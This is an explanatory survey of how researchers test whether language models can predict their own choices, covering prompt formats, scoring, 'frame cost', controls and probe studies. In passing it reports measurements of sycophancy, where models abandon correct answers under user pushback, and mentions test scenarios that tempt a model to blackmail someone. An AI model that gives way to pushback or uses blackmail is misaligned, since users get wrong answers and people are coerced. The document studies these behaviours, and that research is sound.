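# Self-prediction prompts and the measurement of self-knowledge in language models

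## How is a model's self-knowledge tested by asking it to predict its choices?

A self-prediction test measures how well a language model can predict its own behaviour. The researcher gives the model a task and records what it does. In a separate prompt, the researcher describes or quotes the same task and asks the model what it would do. If the predictions match the behaviour often enough, the model may know something about itself. Researchers still disagree about how much such results prove. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes as mixed the evidence that models have special access to their own inner states.

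*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In its example, after "So long and thanks for", the word "all" gets a probability of 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. To produce text, a program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text. A prompt is the text a user supplies, and the model's answer is a continuation of it. A model therefore has a probability for each possible answer to a question, rather than one fixed answer, and these probabilities depend on the whole prompt, including the instructions and the words around the question.

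The original task prompt is the one in which the model makes the choice to be predicted, and the model's policy is the set of probabilities of its possible answers to that prompt. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, write the policy as π(a|s), the probability of output a given the text s. These probabilities can change when the text changes.

Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Jurafsky and Martin point out that prompting changes only the context and the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes. The model therefore uses the same weights for two separate prompts but carries no memory from one to the other. Commercial services usually work this way too. For example, Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless, meaning that developers resend the whole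 conversation with each request unless they use a trial feature that stores it for a short time. A model answering a prediction prompt therefore cannot look up what it did in the task and has to make a forecast from the same weights and a different text.

### One decision in two prompts

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) built the format that many later studies use. In their example, the original task prompt asks whether a company should charge its customers for software updates and gives two options. Option A supports the charge, and option B calls it unnecessary. The model replies with a letter, say A.

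The prediction prompt opens with "Suppose you were asked the following" and repeats the question and both options. The model then predicts, yes or no, whether it would have chosen the more wealth-seeking option. The prediction is correct if it matches the model's own choice in the task. Here "yes" is correct because the model chose A, but it would be wrong if the model had chosen B.

Binder and colleagues ask the model to predict a property of its answer rather than the answer itself. If asked for the answer itself, a model could ignore the opening words of the prompt, answer the quoted question as if it were the task, and get full marks without predicting anything. Giving a property of the answer requires at least one further step. Besides wealth-seeking, the properties include the second character of a completion, whether the next number in a sequence is even, and whether the answer to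 a multiple-choice question is one of two named letters.

This protects some items better than others. In the software example, the property picks out exactly one option, so a model that just answers the quoted question only has to convert "A" to "yes". Asking for the second character requires more work, but a correct reply gives less information about the choice. "Mongolia" and "Portugal" both have "o" as their second letter, so a model can give the right character while predicting the wrong country.

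In self-prediction, a model such as Meta's Llama predicts its own choice, for example whether it would charge for updates, while in cross-prediction another model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, predicts what Llama would choose. Researchers need cross-prediction because a model can predict its own choices well without relying much on knowledge of itself. Perhaps almost every model would pick the profitable option and could guess that other models would too.

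Privileged access is information a model has about itself that an equally informed outsider could not obtain as reliably. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can recognise without watching how you behave. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) require that a model's report depend on internal states beyond what the input provides. Otherwise the model is predicting its behaviour from the prompt, as an outsider could. The usual check is to give an outsider the same material. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a model writes a sentence and then judges its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is. Other models judge the writer's temperature from the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the writer was no more accurate than the other models,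 so its correct reports needed no inside information.

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer, such as a paragraph on customer loyalty before it chooses A or B. Binder et al. and Naphade et al. both forbid it in the prediction prompt. A model allowed to reason in writing could do the task and report the result, which would be more a second attempt than a forecast.

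### Scores and the baseline

The simplest score is agreement, the share of items on which the model's prediction matches its behaviour. If a model correctly predicts 70 of its 100 choices, agreement is 70%.

A self-prediction score means little without a baseline. In a hypothetical example from Binder and colleagues, a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time. A forecaster that always answers "even" would score 80% without reading any of the sequences. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) ask models whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. If a model's answer changes on only 5% of items, always predicting "no" scores 0.95. They therefore also report a skill score, which measures improvement over a simple rule based on the model's overall behavior that ignores the particular item. A skill score of zero means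 the model predicts itself no better than that rule does.

Agreement also treats a model's behaviour as a single fact, when the policy is a set of probabilities. If a model picks A 60% of the time, then even a forecaster that knows the policy exactly can name its next choice only 60% of the time. One remedy is to ask for the probability itself. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence then measures how far the predicted probabilities q lie from the actual ones p:

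KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

The sum runs over the possible answers x. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If a model chooses A 80% of the time and B 20%, a forecast of 50% for each gives a divergence of about 0.19, and a forecast of 20% for A and 80% for B gives about 0.83. Naphade and colleagues use this score on ethical dilemmas with two options, averaging over ten runs to estimate each distribution.

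Studies that ask a model to forecast how often it will do something across many situations commonly score the forecasts by correlation. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests for sycophancy, the tendency to give way to the user, among other things. It measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The correlation r between forecast and measured rates across subjects shows whether the model can tell the subjects in which it gives way often from those in which it rarely does. A model that forecasts 0% for every subject, as Llama-3.3-70B did, gets no credit because its forecasts don't rank the subjects. Correlation doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. Forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30% correlate perfectly with true rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, though each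 is 30 points too low. The paper therefore also reports the average size of the error and its direction.

### Three things called self-knowledge

Researchers use "self-knowledge" for different abilities, and a model may have one without the others. It may be able to predict a single answer, as in the software example, or a rate across situations, such as how often it gives way to pushback on legal questions compared with chemistry questions. Or it may be able to report an internal state, such as which concept is active in its network while it reads a sentence.

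A model that correctly predicts one answer may still be unable to estimate how often it behaves a certain way. When a prompt quotes the question, the model has everything it needs to try the task, but when a prompt describes a situation in general terms, the model has to imagine the cases and judge how it would act in most of them. A model can also badly misjudge its rate on a single prompt. Zeng and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.7 a programming exercise and asked how likely its code was to call any of a list of built-in functions. The model put the probability at 0.92, but only one of five sampled solutions did so, a rate of 0.20. They chose the case to illustrate failure, so it does not show how common such errors are. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because if the true rate were 0.92, only about 2 in 10,000 sets of five solutions would include one or fewer that called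 a listed function.

Neither kind of forecast is a report on an internal state. Zeng and colleagues count a forecast as a success whenever it matches behaviour, whether it came from internal access, cues in the prompt or general knowledge of how language models act. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires a model's description of itself to be grounded as well as accurate. A grounded description would have been different if the internal state had been different. If a model describes itself as a transformer-based language model only because it learned the phrase in training, the description is accurate but not grounded. Lindsey tests for grounding with concept injection, which involves adding the activation pattern of a known concept to the network and checking whether the model reports the concept.

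Asking a model to predict its own behaviour is appealing partly because it could save resources. Behavioural tests cover only a fraction of the settings in which people use a model, and Blandfort and Pawar note that long tasks with tools and several parties take substantial resources to build and are hard to measure faithfully. If a model could predict its behaviour in such tasks, developers could check its safety with less effort. Predictions save nothing on short tasks, where Binder and colleagues concede that one could simply run the model. They become useful when running the model is difficult, but that difficulty also makes them hardest to verify.

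Another motive is transparency. Lindsey suggests that grounded answers about a model's reasoning could make its behaviour easier for users to understand. Binder and colleagues hope that models could report unintended goals that developers would otherwise have to find by examining the network's internals.

Self-knowledge also matters for the welfare of the models themselves. If a model had states that mattered morally, the obvious way to learn about them would be to ask, but its answer would be weak evidence if it only echoed the training text or the question. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that when the prompt had already told a model that it has no inner life, the model denied being conscious in 92.0% of cases, and that the denials disappeared when the question was about a sentence instead. Because nobody can check a report of suffering against the suffering itself, Binder and colleagues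 look to training on reports about behaviour, which can be checked, as preparation for reports that can't be.

### Early tests and the problem of the second prompt

Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) used an earlier format to test self-prediction in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*. They measured "hypothetical consistency", a model's ability to predict its output in another context. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models the beginning of a passage and five possible continuations: the model's own, those of three other models, and the one in the original source. The three smaller models scored at about the chance rate of 20%, and the largest, davinci-003, reached 26% to 31% on Wikipedia passages.

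The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, is another early example and is now mainly of historical interest. It uses a range of tasks to measure a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. One of these tasks, Predict Tokens, closely resembles self-prediction. GPT-4o scored 0.26 on it, and 0.41 after Binder and colleagues trained the model to predict its own outputs. Its score on the whole dataset rose only from 0.47 to 0.48.

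A model can also score low on the test by Chen and colleagues without lacking self-knowledge. One of their four templates has the model complete a sentence that begins "I predict that the next 3 words after" and then quotes the passage. A reader could easily take this as a request for the words that really come next in the article. Those words were on the list, and choosing them counted as an error. Each prompt included solved examples that pointed to the intended reading, but a model that still misunderstood the question would lose marks. Chen and colleagues treat the prediction prompt as a rewording of the original, to which a consistent model should respond in the same way, so they count any mismatch as an inconsistency, whatever its cause.

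Models often answer the same question differently when it is rephrased, even when it isn't about themselves. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics, and found that good accuracy on each phrasing did not guarantee stable answers across phrasings, even with the facts held fixed. A prediction prompt changes more than the phrasing. It asks about a decision instead of asking for one, and it often removes the room to reason that the original task allowed. A mismatch between prediction and choice may therefore come from the change of prompt rather than a lack of self-knowledge, and a match may occur because the model answered the quoted question instead of predicting its own choice. The score alone cannot separate the effect of self-knowledge from the effect of the prompts.

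## How can the effect of the prompt be separated from a lack of self-knowledge?

To estimate the effect of the prompt in a self-prediction test, a researcher can also measure how often the model repeats its choice when it gets the original task prompt again, and how often a different model makes the same choice when it does the task itself. Neither measurement involves prediction, so together they show what scores to expect from models that simply do the task.

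### Frame cost

Let T be the target model, whose choices the researcher wants to forecast, and let P be an outsider. The calculation uses four scores, each of which is the share of items on which a forecast matches T's recorded choice.

- R, the test-retest ceiling, takes T's answer in a fresh run of the original task prompt as the forecast.
- O, the own-answer baseline, takes P's own answer to the original task prompt as the forecast.
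- s, the self-prediction score, takes T's answer to the prediction prompt.
- c, the cross-prediction score, takes P's answer to a prediction prompt about T.

Frame cost is the drop in accuracy when a model's answer in the prediction prompt replaces its answer in the original task prompt as the forecast. The field has no settled term for this drop, so "frame cost" is a working name. Each model has its own:

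cost_self = R − s

cost_other = O − c

Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

s − c = (R − O) − (cost_self − cost_other)

The left side is the self-advantage, which many studies treat as evidence of self-knowledge. R − O measures resemblance, or how much better T's answers match T's earlier choices than P's answers do. The last bracket is how much more the prediction prompt lowers T's accuracy than P's.

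Two invented cases show why the self-advantage is hard to read without the other terms.

| Case | R | O | s | c | cost_self | cost_other | s − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt costs T more than P | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Both models ignore the wrapper | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

In the top row, T resembles itself 0.15 more than P resembles T, but the prediction prompt lowered T's score by 0.20 and P's by only 0.06. As a result, T predicts itself only 0.01 better than P predicts T, and a researcher who looked at s and c alone would conclude that T has no special knowledge of itself. T may have misread the question, or it may be unable to report outside the task what it does during the task.

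In the bottom row, both models ignore the wrapper (the words that turn the quoted question into a hypothetical) and answer the question itself. T repeats its own answer and scores 0.95, while P gives its own opinion and scores 0.80. The self-advantage of 0.15 arises only because T's answers resemble its own more closely than P's do, though it could be mistaken for privileged access. The prompt can therefore hide self-knowledge or produce a score that looks like it.

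Frame cost can also be negative. If P adjusts its forecasts to account for T being more cautious, it might score 0.85 where its own answers would score 0.80. T can also score above R, which is a benchmark and not a strict limit. If T picks A 60% of the time and B 40%, two separate runs agree in only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases, while a forecaster that always names A is right in 60%. For the same reason, an outsider that always picks A matches T better than T matches itself, which makes R − O negative even though both models pick A most often. Researchers can avoid this by running each model many times and comparing estimated probabilities instead of single answers.

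Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested for introspection while controlling for the similarity between models. They measured 21 open models' knowledge of grammar directly, by comparing the probabilities each model assigns to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, and by prompting, asking the model which sentence is better English. They then checked how well each model's answers matched its own probabilities and those of every other model. They point out that a model is always most similar to itself, so its answers should fit its own probabilities best even if it cannot introspect. They would therefore count a better fit as evidence of introspection only if it remained after a regression controlled for similarity.

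Some of the models tested were pairs that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training, so each was almost a copy of the other. A model's answers fitted its own probabilities about as well as they fitted those of its near-copy. The fit differed significantly only for unrelated models. Misunderstanding of the questions is unlikely to explain this result, since all the models answered the grammar questions with above-chance accuracy.

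Lindsey draws a different conclusion from this and related work. He accepts that the results do not show models observing their own processing, but he attributes the self-advantage to privileged access because a model has its own learned abstractions. He thinks part of the resemblance that Song and colleagues subtract is worth explaining.

### Is the gap a finding or a fault of the test?

The same kind of disagreement affects R − s. If self-knowledge means being able to say, outside the task, what one would do in it, then a wrong answer to the prediction prompt is a failure of self-knowledge whatever caused it, and the gap is a finding about self-knowledge. This is a sensible definition for a developer who wants to rely on the answers. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a school-level maths problem that both solve correctly, with the answer 623. When they added a short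 misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini in all ten. Both models answered no when asked whether the edit would change their answer. Anyone who trusted those replies would have used a prompt that reliably produced wrong answers, and it would not have helped them that a different question might have elicited a correct prediction.

If self-knowledge means information the model holds, the prediction prompt is a measuring instrument with its own errors, which account for part of the gap. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured a case where the two definitions give very different results. They gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences, altered its internal activations on one of them, and asked which sentence they had altered. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They also trained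 a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations from outside, to find the altered sentence. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of base training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

The finished base model's answers also depended heavily on the test setting. It scored 89.6% when Rubin and colleagues altered the activations at layer 0, near the network's input, but 37.7% at layer 6. A researcher who had tried only layer 6 would have badly underestimated what the model could report.

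However, the probe is a very lenient test of whether a network holds information. Using the same setting, Rubin and colleagues found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time in a network with random, untrained weights, which few people would credit with self-knowledge. A classifier can extract a fact from a network's activations even if the network does not use that fact.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied information that a model clearly uses. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences over five attributes. One character might care about the noise and price of washing machines. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to state how much weight each attribute carries, then compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices.

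Early in training, the choices followed the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but the stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights behind the choices. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had never included any reports. The model had changed while the request for a report stayed the same, so the low early score does not show that the request was impossible to answer.

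Atkinson and colleagues also traced which parts of the added weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting in 32 pairs of models, where one model in each pair reported its preferences accurately and the other did not. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The similarity between the choosing and reporting patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. They hypothesize that a preference stored late in the network comes too late for the machinery that puts it into words. By the standard of information held, the early model knew its preferences, because it acted on them, but it could not report them, and there is little reason to think that a better-worded prompt would have fixed this.

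The same dispute arises when a model's prediction matches its behavior. When Binder and colleagues presented their results in the LessWrong post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, commenters objected that putting a question inside a hypothetical only rephrases it. A model would then beat outsiders by giving the same answer twice, as in the bottom row of the table. The researchers pointed to their property questions, in which a model that would continue a list of countries with "Honduras" has to name a letter of that word instead. A commenter called Thane replied that the model just works out the next country and takes the letter, without considering itself.

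The researchers conceded that the words "if you were asked" might not matter much, but they defended the result on two other grounds. First, models without special training often predict themselves badly. GPT-3.5, for example, predicted its own behaviour less well than Llama 70B did, which should not happen if those words only reworded the question. This is good evidence that the wording makes self-prediction harder for untrained models, but it doesn't show how a trained model overcomes the difficulty. Second, they argued that simulating oneself is a real way to learn about oneself. A person can discover something about their own values by imagining whether they would pull the lever in the trolley problem, the thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save several.

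Singh and colleagues summarise a philosophical version of this argument. On an inner-sense view, knowing your own mind means representing your own mental state, somewhat as perception represents the outside world. On a "transparent" view, you find out whether you believe something by considering whether it is true. A model that answers the quoted question and reports the result follows the transparent procedure quite closely, so the match would count as self-knowledge on that view but not on the inner-sense view. Singh and colleagues criticise claims of inner sense, and they regard the transparent standard as easier to meet.

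No value of R − s can settle which definition is right or locate the loss. Blandfort and Pawar list eight places where a self-prediction can go wrong. The researcher turns an idea into a question, the model interprets it, finds the relevant information about itself and words an answer, and the researcher converts the answer into a forecast. Circumstances and chance then affect the behaviour, and the scoring may add errors. The whole comparison also assumes that the same disposition governs both the answer and the behaviour. Of the eight, only a failure to find the relevant information corresponds directly to a lack of self-knowledge. A frame cost of 0.20 could come entirely from that failure or entirely from a misunderstanding of the question.

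### Controls and what they remove

Repeated runs account for chance by supplying R. Without R, a researcher may blame a model for failing to predict behaviour that was close to random. Blandfort and Pawar used repeated measurements to decide which results to score. They excluded six combinations of model and test because the measured behaviour was too noisy, and nine because the model never showed the behaviour, as with GPT-5.5 in scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone. They also repeated the predictions, whose reliability was between 0.8 and 0.95. The models gave stable answers that were often wrong, so random variation in the answers cannot explain the poor scores.

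A researcher can measure the effect of new wording in general by paraphrasing the original task prompt while still asking the model to make the choice. If the top-row model from the table matched its earlier choices on 90% of the paraphrased items, then 0.05 of its 0.20 frame cost would be due to new wording in general.

Prediction prompts need paraphrases too. Blandfort and Pawar reworded the descriptions in a set of questions about how AI agents in general would behave, changing "you" to "an AI assistant" but keeping the facts and their order. The correlation between forecasts and behaviour fell from 0.19 to 0.06. If a study uses only one wording, its result may depend as much on that wording as on the model.

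Some models favour whichever option comes first, or second, regardless of its content, and swapping the order of the options controls for this. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, found that a small Llama model changed its choice 78% of the time when they swapped the options. Such a model could pick the first option in both prompts and seem to have self-knowledge if the order was the same, or to lack it if the order was reversed. Song and colleagues averaged over both orders in their questions that offered a choice of two sentences. Babu and colleagues did the same, and also discarded 90 of their 200 candidate questions because too many models changed their majority choice with the order.

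Examples in a prompt can make models favor the first option when they otherwise wouldn't. Babu and colleagues showed models a list of another model's choices, with the chosen option always placed first. The models then chose the first option on 62.7% of new questions, compared with 49.5% under an ordinary prompt. When Babu and colleagues shuffled the order of the options in the list, the rate fell to about 51%.

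A more direct control keeps the wrapper but drops the request to predict. The prompt still begins with "Suppose you were asked the following" and quotes the question, but it ends with a request to answer it. If the top-row model scored 0.80 on this version, the wrapper would account for 0.15 of its frame cost and the request to predict for the other 0.05. If the model's answers to this version match its predictions item by item, even where both differ from its original choice, it is probably answering the quoted question in both cases. For questions about properties, the equivalent is to compare asking for a letter of "your response" with asking for a letter of the next country, as Thane's objection implies.

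Naphade and colleagues come close to this control with their ethical dilemmas. They ask the model either for its probabilities of taking each action or for the probabilities its "future self" will give after reasoning step by step. Both prompts use the same dilemma, but the second asks for a prediction and also concerns an answer reached after deliberation. Either change could cause a difference between the two replies.

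The generic-subject control replaces "you" with AI agents in general. If accuracy stays the same, as it did for Blandfort and Pawar, the forecasts probably rest on knowledge of AI systems as a group. This inference only works if nothing but the subject changes. In their original version, the generic question also had an extra introduction and was about 100 agents, while the description of the situation still used "you". A model might therefore have imagined itself in the situation and reported that. To change only the subject, they ran four combinations, with the final question about either the model or agents in general and the description before it in either the second or the third person.

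Even with a clean swap, a model can still work through the task itself and present the result as what agents generally do. Blandfort and Pawar saw signs of this when they showed models exam questions and asked how well another model, identified by name, would score. The forecasts correlated at 0.28 with the forecaster's own results and at 0.21 with the predicted model's results. This suggests that cross-predictions can contain a good deal of the outsider's own answers, which is what O measures. The pattern needs confirmation because it comes from the data they used to tune their methods, and a related self-advantage on the same exam did not reappear on the held-out test data.

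### Items on which models disagree

When two models usually make the same choices, one can predict the other well by giving its own answers. Anything that only the target model knows then makes a difference on just a few items, so any self-advantage will be small. Song and colleagues therefore limited their grammar analysis to 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of models disagreed.

Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used probes instead of prediction prompts. They trained each probe to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using activations from either the target or a different model as it read the question. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the questions covered facts and mathematics. On the full set of factual questions, another model's activations were about as informative as the target's own for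 two of the three targets. On mathematics, this was true for all three.

The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe that had only learned when Gemma succeeds could therefore predict much of Llama's success too. Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because the two models' labels are exact opposites there, and a probe could succeed by learning when the outsider succeeds and predicting the opposite. The target's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% in every comparison on factual questions, but none on mathematical ones.

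The advantage on factual questions appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew with depth. Ashuach and colleagues consider this consistent with models retrieving facts from memory, which differs from one model to another, whereas any capable reader may be able to see how hard a mathematical problem is. A null result on a full set of questions can thus hide a small private signal. Probes cannot show whether the model could put that signal into words.

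On disagreement items, T and P chose differently, so O is zero by construction. If both models ignore the prediction wrapper and answer the item directly, T repeats its earlier choice and P scores zero. The self-advantage is then as large as it can be, although neither model has predicted anything. These items can show that a forecast contains something specific to T, but using them makes it more important to check that T was forecasting.

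The researcher also has to measure R again on the selected items. Suppose T and P both choose A 90% of the time on some question. If each is run once, they will differ by chance 18% of the time, and in half of those cases T's recorded choice will be the one it rarely makes. A new run of T will then match the recorded choice only 50% of the time, compared with 82% before the selection. This selection effect alone may explain an apparent loss of self-knowledge on disagreement items.

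*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes the opposite approach and compares the target only with outsiders that gave the same answer. A separate predictor forecasts the target's behaviour using an explanation of that answer, written either by the target or by an outsider from another model family. The target's own explanations were more useful for every model family tested. Because the answers were identical, this difference cannot come from the outsider having chosen something else. But two models can reach the same answer for different reasons, so the comparison does not fully remove the effect of resemblance.

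### How much does extra text change a model's choices?

Part of the frame cost may simply come from having more text in the prompt. Babu and colleagues measured this kind of effect in the Quine Test, named after programs that print their own source code. They tested whether a model could describe itself well enough for another model to make the same choices. The models always make the choices themselves and never have to forecast anything. The experiment therefore shows how far an added passage can move a model's choices, but it gives no estimate of the frame cost in a self-prediction study.

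Babu and colleagues had ten models from nine laboratories each make 110 choices between two short options, such as a rounded or an exact figure for a headline. They asked every question four times, twice with the options in each order, under a generic assistant prompt. They compared the probabilities using a fidelity score, which is 1 when two sets of choices have identical probabilities and 0 when they are completely opposed. It is not a percentage of matching answers. Three models had agreed on no more than 75% of majority choices in a pilot, yet their fidelity to one another was between about 0.83 and 0.89.

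When the same model was run again under the same prompt, its average fidelity to its earlier choices was 0.979. Unrelated models scored about 0.89. Each model also wrote a description of itself, which Babu and colleagues put in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question). A description of about 500 words lowered a model's fidelity to its earlier choices to 0.918, roughly two-thirds of the way from 0.979 to the level of an unrelated model.

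Roughly half of the drop from a self-description also occurred with text unrelated to the model or the questions. A passage of similar length about ocean currents lowered average fidelity to 0.954, and one about everyday scenes lowered it to 0.943. Removing the generic prompt and leaving only the question gave 0.960. Models differed widely. Grok-4.3's fidelity fell to 0.843 with its own description but stayed at 0.968 with the passage on ocean currents.

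The additional effect of self-descriptions is less certain than the overall drop. At 500 words it was statistically significant compared with the factual prose but not with the descriptive prose, and at 100 words it was absent. It also may not come from the text being about the model, because another model's self-description lowered fidelity almost as much, to 0.926. Self-descriptions are in the first person and often contain instructions, including, in some cases, to say that the model has no preferences. Any of these features could change the model's choices.

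The results also show that resemblance can be mistaken for self-recognition. Without a description in the prompt, a model's fidelity to its own choices was 0.979, while other models scored 0.892 against those choices, a gap of 0.087. Adding the model's 500-word description of itself lowered its fidelity by 0.061, to 0.918, and the other models' score by 0.017, to 0.875. This halved the gap to 0.043, so the model's remaining lead doesn't show that it recognised itself in the description and made better use of it.

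The other models could use written information. When Babu and colleagues put the author model's actual answers to the 110 questions in the prompt, other models in the first group they tested reached a fidelity of 0.960, and so did the author models. Being the same model gave no measurable advantage when the answers were provided.

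## Why would a prediction prompt change the answer?

Adding even an unrelated passage, such as one about ocean currents, can change a model's choices. A prediction prompt also asks a question about an answer, usually addresses the model as "you", and relies on the model to work out what it would do. Any of these features could make the prediction differ from the choice, as could a ban on written reasoning. Several causes may act at once, but changing the prompt should affect each one differently, so experiments can tell them apart.

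### The extra demand of a question about an answer

To predict the second letter of its next answer, a model has to understand the request, work out the answer, avoid stating it, and identify its second letter. A model that answers the original question reliably may still fail at one of the other steps.

The evidence for this effect comes mostly from research on grammar. Song and colleagues' comparison of a model's sentence probabilities with its answers to questions goes back to *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023). Hu and Levy's example uses the words "The keys to the cabinet". A model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word. A researcher can also quote the words, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as answers.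 Hu and Levy call this a metalinguistic prompt, because answering it requires a judgment about language. A model that handled it perfectly would give the same probabilities both times. The test is therefore close to self-prediction, although the question is about the sentence, not the model.

Hu and Levy tested six models that are now of historical interest: three versions of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. There were four tasks:

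- predicting the last word of a sentence (384 simple factual sentences and 222 from news articles)
- choosing the more plausible of two last words, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the" (395 pairs)
- judging whether a single sentence is good English (735 pairs, one sentence at a time)
- choosing the better of two sentences (the same 735 pairs, side by side)

Each task had three metalinguistic prompts. One was a simple question with the sentence close to where the model answers. Another was an instruction to "a helpful writing assistant". The last was a longer question that put more words between the sentence and the answer.

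The direct probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Hu and Levy also found that the item-by-item correlation between direct and prompted measurements generally weakened as the task became less like predicting a word and as the prompt became less like the bare sentence. They conclude that a model may have the knowledge that a metalinguistic prompt tests even if it fails the prompt. In their preliminary test in Chinese, however, the prompts did better when GPT-3.5 compared sentences. They scored about 0.8 and the direct probabilities only 0.6, perhaps because the extra Chinese text in the prompts helped a model built mainly for English.

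Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked which models are most affected by task demands. The term comes from developmental psychology and refers to obstacles that can make a child fail a test despite having the ability it is meant to measure, such as misunderstanding the question or losing track of information. Infants of six to nine months, for example, look towards an object when they hear its name, before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss their understanding. Hu and Frank expected task demands to affect smaller models more, because a model with fewer parameters may have trouble interpreting a question or retaining an intermediate result while it processes more text.

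They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them tuned to act as an assistant. For word prediction and grammar, they compared direct probabilities with metalinguistic prompts. For reasoning by analogy and trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, they compared choosing from a list of answers with writing the answer out. The gap between the easier and the harder format shrank significantly with model size for word prediction (p = 0.005), analogies (p = 0.009) and, more marginally, grammar (p = 0.046). The trend was not significant for trick questions, and one family of models, Pythia, showed little change with size. The gap also narrowed during the training of a single model, OLMo 7B. Its direct score on word prediction levelled off early, while its prompted score kept rising.

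These results are also old, and no model in the study comes near current ones. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 newer models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. Prompting was again less accurate than comparing sentence probabilities in small models, but it was more accurate in some larger ones. The test concerned emphasis. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" fits and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" does not. When asked which sentence was better, Gemma 4 31B chose the right one up to 95.3% of the time, well above the accuracy of its own sentence probabilities.

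Pasternak argues that models rarely write emphasised words without a reason, and that this rarity makes the sentence probabilities less informative but matters less when a model only has to read the sentences. To test this, Pasternak replaced the capitals and italics with random strings of symbols, which a model is even less likely to write. Asking the model which sentence is better then significantly outperformed the probabilities in 12 of 34 comparisons, up from 5.

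For a capable model, then, the extra demand may be small, and a question may even draw out knowledge that the model doesn't show in its own writing. That knowledge would not help the model predict itself, because the correct answer in a self-prediction test is whatever the model chose, whereas Pasternak's items have a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model. A model that judges better than it acts will lose marks when it predicts the better answer instead of the one it chose.

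A researcher can measure part of the demand by supplying the answer. For example, a model might predict the second letter of its next country correctly 70% of the time. If it is right only 75% of the time when the prompt supplies the country, its errors come mostly from spelling. The demand should also be much the same when the prompt asks about another model, so it would largely cancel out of the self-advantage if the target and outsider were equally capable. But it would put a weak target at a disadvantage when compared with a strong outsider. This may partly explain why Llama 70B predicted GPT-3.5's behaviour better than GPT-3.5 did.

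### A trained way of talking about itself

The word "you" in a prediction prompt may also affect the answer. Developers train assistants on example conversations, some of which include statements about what the assistant is and what it can't do. A prediction prompt could lead the model to answer from such a statement without working through the task.

*Who Put the I in AI?* shows how strongly one trained self-description depends on framing. The study presented ten statements about inner life to a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant in five framings and collected 25 answers for each combination. The share of answers denying consciousness or inner life ranged from the 92.0% mentioned earlier, when the prompt first stated that the model has no inner life, to 2.4%, when the prompt quoted a statement and asked what had produced it. The share was 58.8% for the plain question. The other two framings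 were a story about a chatbot and a report that someone had questioned the model.

The 89.6-point difference exaggerates how inconsistent the model is, because some framings elicit something other than its answer about itself, such as a character's line in a story. Only the plain question and the version with the added statement are the same question, and the results for these two differ by 33.2 points. The base model, which had only learned to continue text, already varied by 43.2 points across the five framings and by 12.4 points between those two. Assistant training therefore more than doubled an existing difference between the two versions of the same question.

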